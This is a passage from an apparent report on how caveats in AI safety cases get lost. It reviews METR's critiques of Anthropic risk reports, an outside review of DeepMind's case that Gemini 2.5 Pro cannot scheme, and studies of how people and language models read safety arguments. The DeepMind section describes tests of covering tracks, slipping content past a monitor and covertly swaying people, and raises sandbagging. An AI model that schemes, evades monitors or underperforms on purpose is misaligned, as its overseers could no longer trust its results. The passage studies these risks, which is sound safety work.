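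Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know whether the people who ran the survey also wrote the risk report. If they did, somebody lost the details by shortening a result, without any handoff. This makes little difference to a presenter, who gets the short version either way. But it matters a lot when asking whether details get lost because different people do the survey and write the report, and we can't answer that from the trace.

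METR expected Anthropic to correct both the missing answer and the missing word, and prepared an updated review on that basis.

### Why "under 50%" can't support "very low"

Even if all sixteen employees had answered that the chance was under 50%, with no follow-up needed, the survey couldn't have supported Anthropic's conclusion. "Under 50%" was the lowest answer available, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%.

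Surveying more people wouldn't show where between 0% and 50% they would put the chance. The sixteen people who answered "under 50%" were all giving an opinion about the same event, so it would be wrong to multiply 0.5 by itself sixteen times and get about 0.0015%. That calculation is for sixteen independent events. M's 40 attempts at a network intrusion were at least separate, so each failure gave the developer new evidence about the success rate. A seventeenth answer of "under 50%" would only give Anthropic a little more evidence of how widely its staff held that view.

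A high chance of automation need not mean a high chance of catastrophe, since most ways of automating research might end harmlessly. If the chance of automation were 45% and the chance of catastrophe after automation were one in a thousand, the combined risk would be about one in 2,200. Anthropic could have argued this way, but it focused on what the model could do and treated the model's inability to fully automate research as sufficient for calling the risk low. That argument works only if the chance of automation is small, which the survey could not show.

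METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. But more precise answers would help only if staff could make such estimates well. The reviewers doubted this because of their own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and were especially sceptical of people's guesses about the upper limits of a model they had hardly used. The survey's wording may also have made the answers less reliable. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for ruling a capability threshold in or out, and described the key table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see".

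Two other steps in the argument lacked support. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields, assuming that automation would appear in AI research first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. A model could therefore fall below Anthropic's threshold and still create the risk the threshold was meant to detect.

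The reviewers still agreed with the risk report's conclusion. They relied on their own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating any risky field of science. They would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A presenter who defended the conclusion in May 2026 by citing the survey would therefore have been right about the risk but given a poor reason. A committee member who had read the system card could have asked about the five people, and the risk report would not have helped the presenter answer.

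### Redacted text and evidence that was never there

Some of what presenters and readers lack is missing on purpose. To judge Anthropic's redactions, METR applied four tests:

- Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: are the publicly stated reasons good ones?
- Balance: does the redaction weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
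- Materiality: does the hidden text bear on any of the reviewers' substantive disagreements with the report?

The 2025 report did fairly well on this. Its redactions were small and marked where they occurred, and they covered details of training and internal research that could have helped competitors. METR made one recommendation, that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence for two claims: that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 differed little from Opus 4. Anthropic added some details to the public version. The redactions of this evidence were the only ones that mattered to the reviewers' assessment, and the reviewers could not directly verify the underlying estimates of computing power.

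The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside. METR would also have changed the label on another redaction from "public safety" to public safety and operational security.

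These tests apply only to text removed from a document. In May there were no specific redactions to judge, because Anthropic had never included the survey questions or much of its monitoring data in the report. METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. It had likewise set aside the information it received by private correspondence in March. A report can therefore pass all four tests while its readers lack the evidence they most need, with no redaction mark to show them that it is missing.

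### Reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next full risk report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and in it the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from February's "very low" to "low".

METR lists a 20 October review of the misalignment section and a 5 November review of the section on automated R&D. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. This is much the same verdict as in the spring.

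On 5 November METR also published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says lasted 11 weeks. METR had much more access than the earlier reviews had involved. Its account, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists about 15 interviews with key staff (the 2025 checklist had led to one), benchmark scores for unreleased models, and frequent meetings with two researchers who METR believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up.

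METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. The two statements are about different things at different times, so they don't contradict each other. A presenter would need to understand both measurements to explain that at a hearing.

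The investigators had access to documents, data and the authors for eleven weeks. Even so, their understanding of what might slow progress down changed several times as they received more detailed information, and thezvi quotes them as saying they are not confident in their current assessment. A presenter who has only a briefing pack will probably understand less.

The public version contains much less than METR saw, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers have to take the redacted evidence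 on trust, much as a committee does when a presenter vouches for her colleagues.

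## What outside readers could recover from published cases

METR could question Anthropic's staff, but most readers of a published safety case have only the document. A presenter who inherits a case after its authors have moved on is in much the same position. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of what such a reader can work out. It describes how a team of outsiders critically examined a case that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. The case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend.

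### DeepMind's two branches

In one branch of the case, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. A model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself and its surroundings, can use them, and looks for more.

In the other branch, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, based on its performance on tasks that serve as proxies for real sabotage. Five tests cover stealth. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in another, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it. Eleven more cover situational awareness, and the model can finish most of them only if it realises that it has to edit a configuration file.

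If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one is safe. The reviewers doubted that it requires both, because a model without situational awareness might find the relevant facts in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They therefore wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities, which is harder. If someone is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth, 80% confident that it lacks awareness, and treats the two judgments as independent, she can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one ability but only 64% confident that it lacks both. The two judgments probably aren't independent, because a model that failed tests on purpose would make both sets of results unreliable.

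DeepMind set the bar for stealth so high because of an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed. The reviewers point out that this assumes that oversight of people has worked, that DeepMind will watch its AI systems at least as closely, and that AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

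### How six people read it

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the case, clarified what the top claim meant before the project started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the reviewers would not influence one another. The team then checked the scope of the case and drew up its own model of the system and the ways it could do harm. Two members each searched one branch for defeaters, then criticised each other's work. The team also looked for counter-examples, read the literature that DeepMind had cited and weighed the test results. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not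 justify its conclusion. These concerned DeepMind's use of the tests, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of any assurance about the company's processes and safety culture.

The team's pooled notes from its first reading already included many of the problems it later analysed in more detail, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had found more of them. The team never fully analysed a few of its early doubts. For example, DeepMind called its case an inability argument, but the case relied so heavily on human oversight that it looked partly like a control argument.

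The published list has 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already raised 10 of them. It had noted, for instance, that AI might act too fast for human overseers and that its tests of human performance involved very few people. A presenter who had read the document carefully could say a lot about what might overturn the conclusion, but would struggle to explain why DeepMind accepted those doubts, because DeepMind neither estimated the risks nor gave reasons for accepting them.

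### What the reviewers couldn't find

| Question | What DeepMind had published | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision did the case support? | A citation of the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whether anyone relied on the case to approve the model, or it was exploratory research |
| What counts as severe harm? | Examples such as cyber offence and self-proliferation | The threshold |
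| Which system does the case cover? | "AI model X", with test results for particular models | Whether X includes tools, memory and monitors |
| Who would use it? | "Internal deployment" | Whether this means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, and which teams would use the model for what |
| How long does the case hold? | Immediate successors within four months | Which changes in the model's behaviour would end it sooner |

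Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Most of the gaps in the table concern objectives and scope. The reviewers also found plenty to criticise in the arguments and evidence, but they could follow both, and they praised DeepMind for its clear structure and for publishing the tests. A presenter with the same document could explain why the tests matter without knowing whether they apply to the system a committee is asking about.

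Which system the case covers affects the whole argument. The reviewers' model of a working deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls and the people who approve the work. They think DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model. That may be slightly overstated, since in the awareness tests the model ran as an agent on a Linux machine and could read configuration files and sometimes its own code. But their worry is reasonable. A deployed system might get situational awareness from stored notes about past sessions, and it might avoid attention because each of its steps looks harmless.

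The reviewers listed 14 purposes that DeepMind might have had for the case, from supporting a deployment to heading off regulation. A later version of DeepMind's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers still judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This was defensible because the model card cited the case, but someone who read it as a research paper would have raised fewer objections.

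Readers could learn little about such questions from the model card. In August 2025, British lawmakers called it "minimal" and complained that it lacked any substantive detail about external evaluations, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting.

### A borrowed definition of severe harm

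The reviewers had to decide how bad "severe" harm is before they could assess whether a model could cause it. They found a definition in another DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), which describes severe harms as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. The paper includes the permanent destruction of humanity, excludes a self-driving car crash, and leaves society to decide on everything in between.

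Barrett and colleagues wrote their own definition of a severe incident, which covers any single incident that caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based the definition on New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, and on a scale from a British security agency.

They had little choice, but as a result DeepMind and its reviewers may be judging different claims. A software failure that cost $2 billion and killed nobody would be severe by the reviewers' definition, but DeepMind could reasonably deny that it had significantly harmed humanity. DeepMind's claim might then be false at the reviewers' threshold even though it was true at its own.

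Other sources define severe harm differently. As the reviewers describe it, the RAISE Act counts an incident that kills or severely injures more than 50 people. An early paper on AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues, which Feakins and colleagues quote, sets the threshold at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A presenter who tells a committee that a model can't cause severe harm probably has some threshold in mind, and so do her listeners, but they may not notice that their thresholds differ.

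### Accidents as evidence about sabotage

DeepMind's bar for stealth depends on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers' main counter-examples are two accidents. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed, even though nobody was evading them.

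CrowdStrike's outage is an example of severe harm by the reviewers' own definition, but Knight Capital's loss isn't, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold.

It's less clear how much we can learn about deliberate harm from an accident. DeepMind's claim isn't limited to deliberate harm, so taken literally it is false if a single accident was severe enough. But the supporting text is about sabotage and takeovers, and the CrowdStrike outage was an accident. The outage shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and cause billions of dollars of damage. A saboteur could submit the same change and would need very little stealth if it looked like an honest mistake.

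However, companies release many updates, and very few cause an outage like this one. Causing one deliberately would require knowing which flaw the checks would miss. That takes technical skill and a good understanding of the company's systems, which for an AI would be a kind of situational awareness. The accident therefore seems to weaken DeepMind's claim about stealth much more than its claim about awareness. Without the stealth claim, the case would rest on the awareness tests alone, which the reviewers thought covered a narrow range of behaviour.

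Jérôme Kerviel, whom the reviewers mention only in passing, may be a better example. He was a trader at the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after he had used fictitious trades to hide enormous unauthorised bets. He deliberately concealed the bets under ordinary oversight. However, he wasn't trying to ruin the bank, and DeepMind could argue that anyone who hides so much for so long is unusually stealthy.

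DeepMind doesn't seem to have replied to any of this in public. Shah and colleagues had already treated mistakes as a separate kind of risk, one that normal safety engineering can greatly reduce. They thought existing practices had made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, partly because the threshold for severe harm is so high. That suggests DeepMind might not count the CrowdStrike outage, but the paper came out a year before the review, so it isn't a reply.

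*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a more recent overview by Shah and Farquhar (2026), two members of DeepMind's safety team, doesn't mention the review either. It does explain that the stealth and awareness tests are meant to assess both what a model could do if nobody monitored it and whether it could evade a monitor when the task requires difficult reasoning. The team used the tests again in its risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, though this doesn't settle whether anyone relied on the 2025 case when releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

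### How far the test results go

The reviewers could analyze the test results more thoroughly because DeepMind had described its tests in detail. For each claim, they asked whether the result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The ratio of those two probabilities measures how strongly the result supports the claim.

Nine of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file problem, and the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in all. To see why this matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that a model lacking situational awareness is twice as likely to fail a given test as one that has it, and that we begin with even odds. After 11 independent failures, the odds that the model lacks awareness would be 2^11, or 2,048 to 1. After three, they would be only 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

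Barrett and colleagues published no such ratios, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they got little direct use from the results. Their verdict, given in words, was that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably do the particular things DeepMind tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in a real deployment.

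The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence for DeepMind and two provided weak evidence against it. In one of the two unfavorable tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

DeepMind had admitted that a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had done nothing to rule this out, even though a model with enough situational awareness to recognise the awareness tests might have a reason to fail them. A presenter who described the results as proof that Gemini lacks situational awareness could not answer this objection.

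### A critique from safety engineering

The review covers one case, while Feakins and colleagues looked at a wider range of documents. Their illustrative list of 13 includes work from the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and the safety policies of Anthropic and DeepMind, but not DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the documents are sketches, templates or proposals, so the critique is mainly about how people plan to write safety cases for frontier AI. None of the documents had gone through formal peer review.

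Besides complaining that developers start too late, Feakins and colleagues object that the field hasn't agreed on what it is trying to prevent. One recognised hazard is a developer specifying a goal for a model that differs from what the developer really wants. This could become a hazardous event when the model might cause billions of dollars of damage, when somebody could reasonably foresee deaths, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who gets to decide. The reviewers had similar trouble with "severe harm", and a separate team found the problem in other documents, so it probably isn't peculiar to DeepMind.

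The critics also worry about proposals to split a safety case into parts, such as a separate case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A decision at one stage can affect the risks at another, and a reader who has only one part can't see the connection. A presenter who receives only the deployment part would have the same difficulty.

Published AI safety cases may also have given some readers the wrong idea. Dillon Bowen and colleagues wrote that under British military standards from 1997, safety evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable interpretation, since the armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it. They suggest that Bowen and colleagues may have picked up the idea from AI safety cases, where much of the argument concerns the decision to deploy.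 That explanation is a guess, but a senator who has read a few AI safety cases could easily make the same mistake.

The two teams might disagree about the value of arguing against a case. Feakins and colleagues are wary of "risk cases", arguments that a system is dangerous, and note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. In their more modest counter-cases against DeepMind, Barrett and colleagues tried to show only that DeepMind hadn't yet justified its claim that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, not that Gemini would cause it.

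### Lost reasoning and absent reasoning

Outsiders who find a gap in a published case can't tell from the text whether the authors never worked out the reasoning, whether they had it but failed to convey it, or whether the developer kept it confidential. Feakins and colleagues, for example, criticised a cyber template for attaching evidence directly to a claim. Its authors may have had a connecting argument in mind, or they may have left it for whichever developer filled in the template.

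Outside information fills some of the gaps in DeepMind's case. In the abstract, DeepMind called its models "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but the top claim in its diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram also left out the restriction to scheming. This looks like the loss of qualifications in the invented chain for M, but it happened within a single document. However, the reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They presumably learned this from Phuong, in which case one conversation was enough to recover the reasoning.

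The threshold for severe harm, by contrast, is probably missing because no one had set one. Shah and colleagues had explicitly declined to do so a month earlier, and several of them also worked on the safety case. DeepMind also acknowledged that certain pass marks in its tests were "somewhat arbitrary", so a presenter could at least tell a committee that there was no deeper reason for them.

For other gaps, outside readers can't tell whether the missing material is unpublished or doesn't exist. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees. The reviewers also said they had no access to whatever engineering records existed, such as the hazard log that would normally accompany a safety case.

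A presenter who can ask the author about a decision also has to be careful. The author can repeat any reasoning that existed at the time, but if there was none, an author preparing for a hearing may come up with a plausible reason on the spot and sincerely believe it was the reason all along. Notes from before the decision would help the presenter tell whether the reasoning is original.

The same ambiguity limits what anyone can conclude from a list of gaps. Counting every gap as reasoning lost in writing would include some reasoning that never existed and miss reasoning whose absence no reader noticed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold evidence say so and explain its role in the argument, which would at least let readers tell which gaps are due to confidentiality.

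## Experiments and surveys on how arguments and caveats are passed on

When six people reviewed DeepMind's safety case, the more experienced ones noticed more of its problems on a first reading. Such differences matter because a presenter usually reads a case alone. Most of the evidence on them comes from small studies in older safety-critical fields, where researchers watched people read, share or criticise safety arguments. None of these studies followed a caveat from its author through a presenter to an audience, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when someone presents another team's case.

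### Two readers, three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) describes how two of the team separately read the same three safety cases, marking every step they thought was faulty and noting why. They then compared notes and agreed on which of the marked steps were fallacies. They had chosen the three cases from eight public ones because a reader could follow them without expert knowledge of the field.

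One case was for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe. Another was for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, and the last was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering Europe's air traffic management. The last column of the table is calculated from the other counts.

| Safety case | What the two people read | Reader A | Reader B | Fallacies in total | Found by both |
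|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Clay repository | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3, of which 1 proved sound | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The two readers' findings overlap little, even allowing for a repeated fallacy in the first case. The same bad inference accounted for 15 of the 29 fallacies there. Reader A marked it a few times and then ignored it, while Reader B marked it every time. Excluding all fallacies of that type, the two readers found 13 other problems in the diagrams, with none in common. Each found two passages with ambiguous or misleading language, again with none in common.

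The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both readers missed. In the whole-airspace case, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the fallacies, his 8 imply a total of about 20, and the pair missed around 6. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The estimate assumes that every fallacy was equally easy to see. Some were surely more obvious, so the real total may be higher, and an overlap of four is too small to give a reliable figure. In the two air traffic cases, each reader alone found only 52% to 71% of the fallacies on the pair's combined list. A presenter who prepares alone may find a similar share of the objections.

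With no answer key, the only check was agreement between two people who had set out to test whether fallacies are common in safety arguments. The vertical separation case was a prose document with the diagrams in an appendix, and they read only the appendix to keep the work manageable. Some of the reasoning they found missing may have been in the prose. If so, they were in much the same position as a presenter who has inherited the diagram without the report.

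One of their examples is a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. The case gave four premises for this claim, but only one concerned validity. The other three were statements that various parts of the training programme had been specified. A presenter who read out all four would sound well prepared, and a committee would have to listen closely to notice that three of them didn't support the claim.

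In the clay repository case, a panel of experts decided which uncertain scenarios to study. Greenwell and colleagues wanted the safety case to include some of the scenarios the panel had rejected, with the reasons. This would help a presenter a good deal, because a questioner who raises an alarming scenario may well pick one the experts had already considered and rejected.

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, for safety professionals without training in logic. One that is relevant to every inability case is "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim only with a lack of evidence against it. This isn't a fallacy if the author can point to a sufficiently exhaustive search for such evidence. The argument about the invented model M depends on this exception, so a witness who says only "M cannot break into networks" leaves out the search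 that supports the claim. The 40 attempts were a search for a successful intrusion, and somebody has to argue that it was thorough enough.

The 2006 paper leaves emotional appeals and wishful thinking off its list of fallacies, on the assumption that they don't appear in written safety arguments. Anyone using the list to check testimony would probably want to add them back. Controlled trials in which students and engineers would judge arguments with and without the list were still only planned, so the paper doesn't show whether the list makes anyone a better reviewer.

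### Diagrams, tables and prose

Supporters of graphical notations such as GSN say that diagrams make arguments easier to explain. Holloway, who prefers words to pictures, doubted in *Safety Case Notations* that this is true for people like him. He had worked on the fallacy study, in which both readers found the clay repository case, written in prose, the most compelling of the three. He also pointed out that lawyers and philosophers, who depend on arguments more than most people, write almost entirely in prose.

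None of this is strong evidence, because the three cases differed in subject, authorship and length as well as notation, and the clay case may have had a better argument.

Holloway wrote out one small GSN argument, about a control system with three hazards, in five text formats: ordinary prose, prose with labelled claims and evidence, an outline, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and nested lists in the style of the programming language LISP. He meant all five to express the same argument, but they don't quite do so. This is relevant to handoffs, although he didn't test any readers.

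One claim in the labelled prose is that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". In the ordinary prose, the wording is the same at first, but later the hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated". That would be true of any identified hazard, even if nobody had done anything about it. This is obviously a slip, but the sentence reads smoothly, and a presenter working from that paragraph could repeat it without noticing that the claim had become empty.

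Part of the argument is that engineers developed the software with enough rigour for the hazards involved, measured on a scale of integrity levels. In the proof, one line states that the primary protection system needs level 4, and another states that it was developed to level 4. The outline has only the second line, so its reader has to look up whether level 4 was enough. The proof may include the first line because its two-column format requires a reason for every step.

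These two details come from one expert's worked example, and he was rewriting it under no pressure. They suggest that changing the format of an argument is a kind of handoff, in which the person rewriting it can lose a step or notice that one is missing.

Holloway wrote in 2008 that apparently nobody had run an experiment to compare notations for safety arguments. He thought this was because experimenters would first have to decide whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. They would also have to choose between ease of writing, reading, checking and updating, and decide who the audience is. Hobbs later ran an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of the safety arguments people write, but it didn't address what readers take away from them, which a presenter needs to know.

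According to Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, experiments in a neighbouring field showed that master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made up of icons. The tables may have been easier to understand because they contained more words, rather than because of their format. So when Labunets and colleagues tested 61 professionals, who had nine years' experience on average, they added a diagram style with text labels.

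This result may not carry over to safety arguments. Readers of a risk table mostly have to find the right row, for example to see which threat goes with which safeguard. Readers of a safety argument have to understand why one statement supports another, and a table has no obvious place to explain that. For M, a table would be a good way to give a presenter the three assumptions and what happens if each one fails, but a poor way to explain why the practice networks are no easier to defend than real ones.

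### What practitioners believe about their own cases

People who work with safety cases tend to think the cases help them communicate. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine of them for 45 to 60 minutes each. They were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal agency that certifies products, and two university researchers. They had 6 to 25 years of experience with cars, railways, medical devices or aircraft.

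Seven of the nine said that the clear structure of a case helps developers and assessors understand each other. One of the government assessors described a case as a way of presenting a design to somebody who knows nothing about it, and said it also let the agency state its objections more precisely. In a follow-up survey, participants rated the importance of this mutual understanding at 3.86 out of 5 on average, the same as for making developers think more rigorously. They rated "easy to engage with" at only 3.14.

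Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, mostly through personal contacts and safety conferences, and nine took part. The average ratings for the benefits are possible with seven answers but not with nine, which suggests that two people skipped those questions. With seven answers, changing one rating from 3 to 5 would raise the average by almost 0.3.

The interviews are more useful on the effect of a case's size. Four participants found the diagrams easy to understand, and one assessor said they were easy "from a high level". But the group rated navigating and understanding large cases as the most serious challenge, especially when the cases were in graphical form. These answers suggest that a diagram gives a newcomer a quick overview but stops helping as the case grows. A presenter might leave the briefing thinking she understands the case when she understands only its outline.

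Five participants recommended surrounding the diagrams with text and tables. A safety analyst with 25 years of experience said he used GSN sparingly and explained each diagram in the text, so that he could see why its parts were there when he reread his own work later. A presenter who didn't write the safety case presumably needs these explanations even more than its author does.

Another suggestion, from a developer, was to have a diverse team discuss the case until they agreed, "especially with people who are not software developers". The developer thought this would raise the team's confidence in the argument, but it might well do so even if the argument were weak.

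These findings are all people's opinions. Nobody in the study had to answer questions about somebody else's case, so Cheng and colleagues couldn't compare how well people thought a case communicated with how well it did. Because the two can differ, a pilot experiment on safety standards by De La Vara, Marin and colleagues (2016) measured them separately. It covered how well and how quickly people understood a standard's requirements, and what benefit they thought they got from a diagram of those requirements.

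### Four parties and one shared case

One way to avoid losing details in a summary is to give everybody the whole case and let them argue about it. Kuramitsu (2016), in *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders’ cross-validation*, tried this with Aspen, a website where students do programming exercises. Four parties from different organisations shared one GSN diagram through a web tool: the owner (Kuramitsu himself), a developer, an operator who had run web services for more than ten years, and a teacher who used Aspen in her classroom.

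Kuramitsu designed his scheme because developers discuss the limitations of their software while building it, but the operators who could use that knowledge never see the discussion. Each element of the diagram carried the name of the person who wrote it. Anyone could attach a rebuttal, meaning an objection to a claim or its evidence, and a claim with no rebuttal counted as approved by everyone. Over 40 revisions, the diagram grew from 4 elements to 134.

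The operator made nine rebuttals to the developer's claims before the service started. The developer had argued that Aspen stored its data safely, and one rebuttal was that a disk could fail. There was no time to change the storage system, so the operator agreed to deal with disk failures while running the service. This handoff seems to have worked well, because the operator found and took charge of a risk that the developer's argument had not dealt with.

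The operator then made claims about how he would detect faults and prevent them from stopping the service. Kuramitsu thought some of the evidence was questionable. The owner and the teacher nevertheless trusted the operator "without any doubt due to their limited knowledge", and they raised no objections except on help-desk support. The service later failed during the project.

All four parties had the same diagram, the same tool and the same right to object. The operator could use them because he knew how web services break, but the teacher lacked that knowledge, and the rules counted her silence as approval. Something similar could easily happen inside an AI company when researchers send a safety case to the policy and legal staff for comments. If no comments come back, the researchers may conclude that their colleagues understood the case, when those colleagues didn't know enough to ask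 anything.

This was a single project with one person in each role, and one participant was the researcher who designed the method. Aspen wasn't safety-critical. No comparison group worked from ordinary documents, so Kuramitsu can't show that the shared diagram produced more objections than an email would have. He concluded that structured arguments make problems easier to find and share across organisations. The nine rebuttals are consistent with his conclusion, but only for people who already have the expertise.

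### Language models as reviewers

A presenter who lacks that expertise could ask a language model to find the weak points for her. An early study had promising results on an easier task. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model 22 questions about a notation in which authors list defeaters and try to eliminate them. Two experts rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40, which the researchers likened to a grade of A. The questions were about the rules of the notation or asked for made-up examples, so the score doesn't show whether the model can find defeaters in a real case. The researchers left that test for later.

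In November 2025, Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four published assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Each model judged each case on four criteria from the GSN standard, which range from whether a reader can follow the argument to whether a critic can defeat it. The researchers tried three ways of instructing the models and repeated everything five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

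One of the researchers then rated every review, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), on how informative it was, how free it was of invented or false statements, and how useful it would be to the people who wrote the case. These are the averages for the hardest criterion, criticism and defeat, when the models got step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

| Model | Informative | Free of false statements | Useful |
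|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

All four models wrote reviews that were almost perfectly informative but only moderately useful. The researchers called a review informative if it described its objections concretely and explained them, which a model can do even for an objection that doesn't matter. The expert who rated the reviews could tell which objections mattered. A presenter who uses the model because she can't judge the case herself would have more trouble, and might spend her preparation time on the wrong objections.

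Gemini made a false statement about the safety case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient at a set rate. The case had two claims with the same label, one that the developers had dealt with the danger of giving too much of the drug and another that they had dealt with the danger of giving too little. Only the second claim had support, but Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the unsupported claim. All four models overlooked some unsupported claims in the cases they reviewed.

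The models also marked the assurance cases' references to outside documents as faults. The documents existed, but the researchers couldn't get them to supply to the models. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had a similar problem when they couldn't tell whether missing reasoning was unpublished or didn't exist.

More detailed instructions improved the reviews a great deal overall, but three of the models that detected an author's use of symbols outside the GSN standard when given simple instructions sometimes missed it when given step-by-step ones. The detailed instructions may have led the models to focus on the listed steps and overlook other problems. Checklists could have the same effect on human reviewers, though Yu and colleagues didn't test any.

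The models' scores for the cases hardly agreed. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and 9 of the 12 were below zero. These values make the disagreement look worse than it was. Every model's average rating was middling, between 2.5 and 3.75, and when ratings bunch together like that, the measure can be close to zero even if they differ little. Still, a presenter couldn't have used a second model to check the first.

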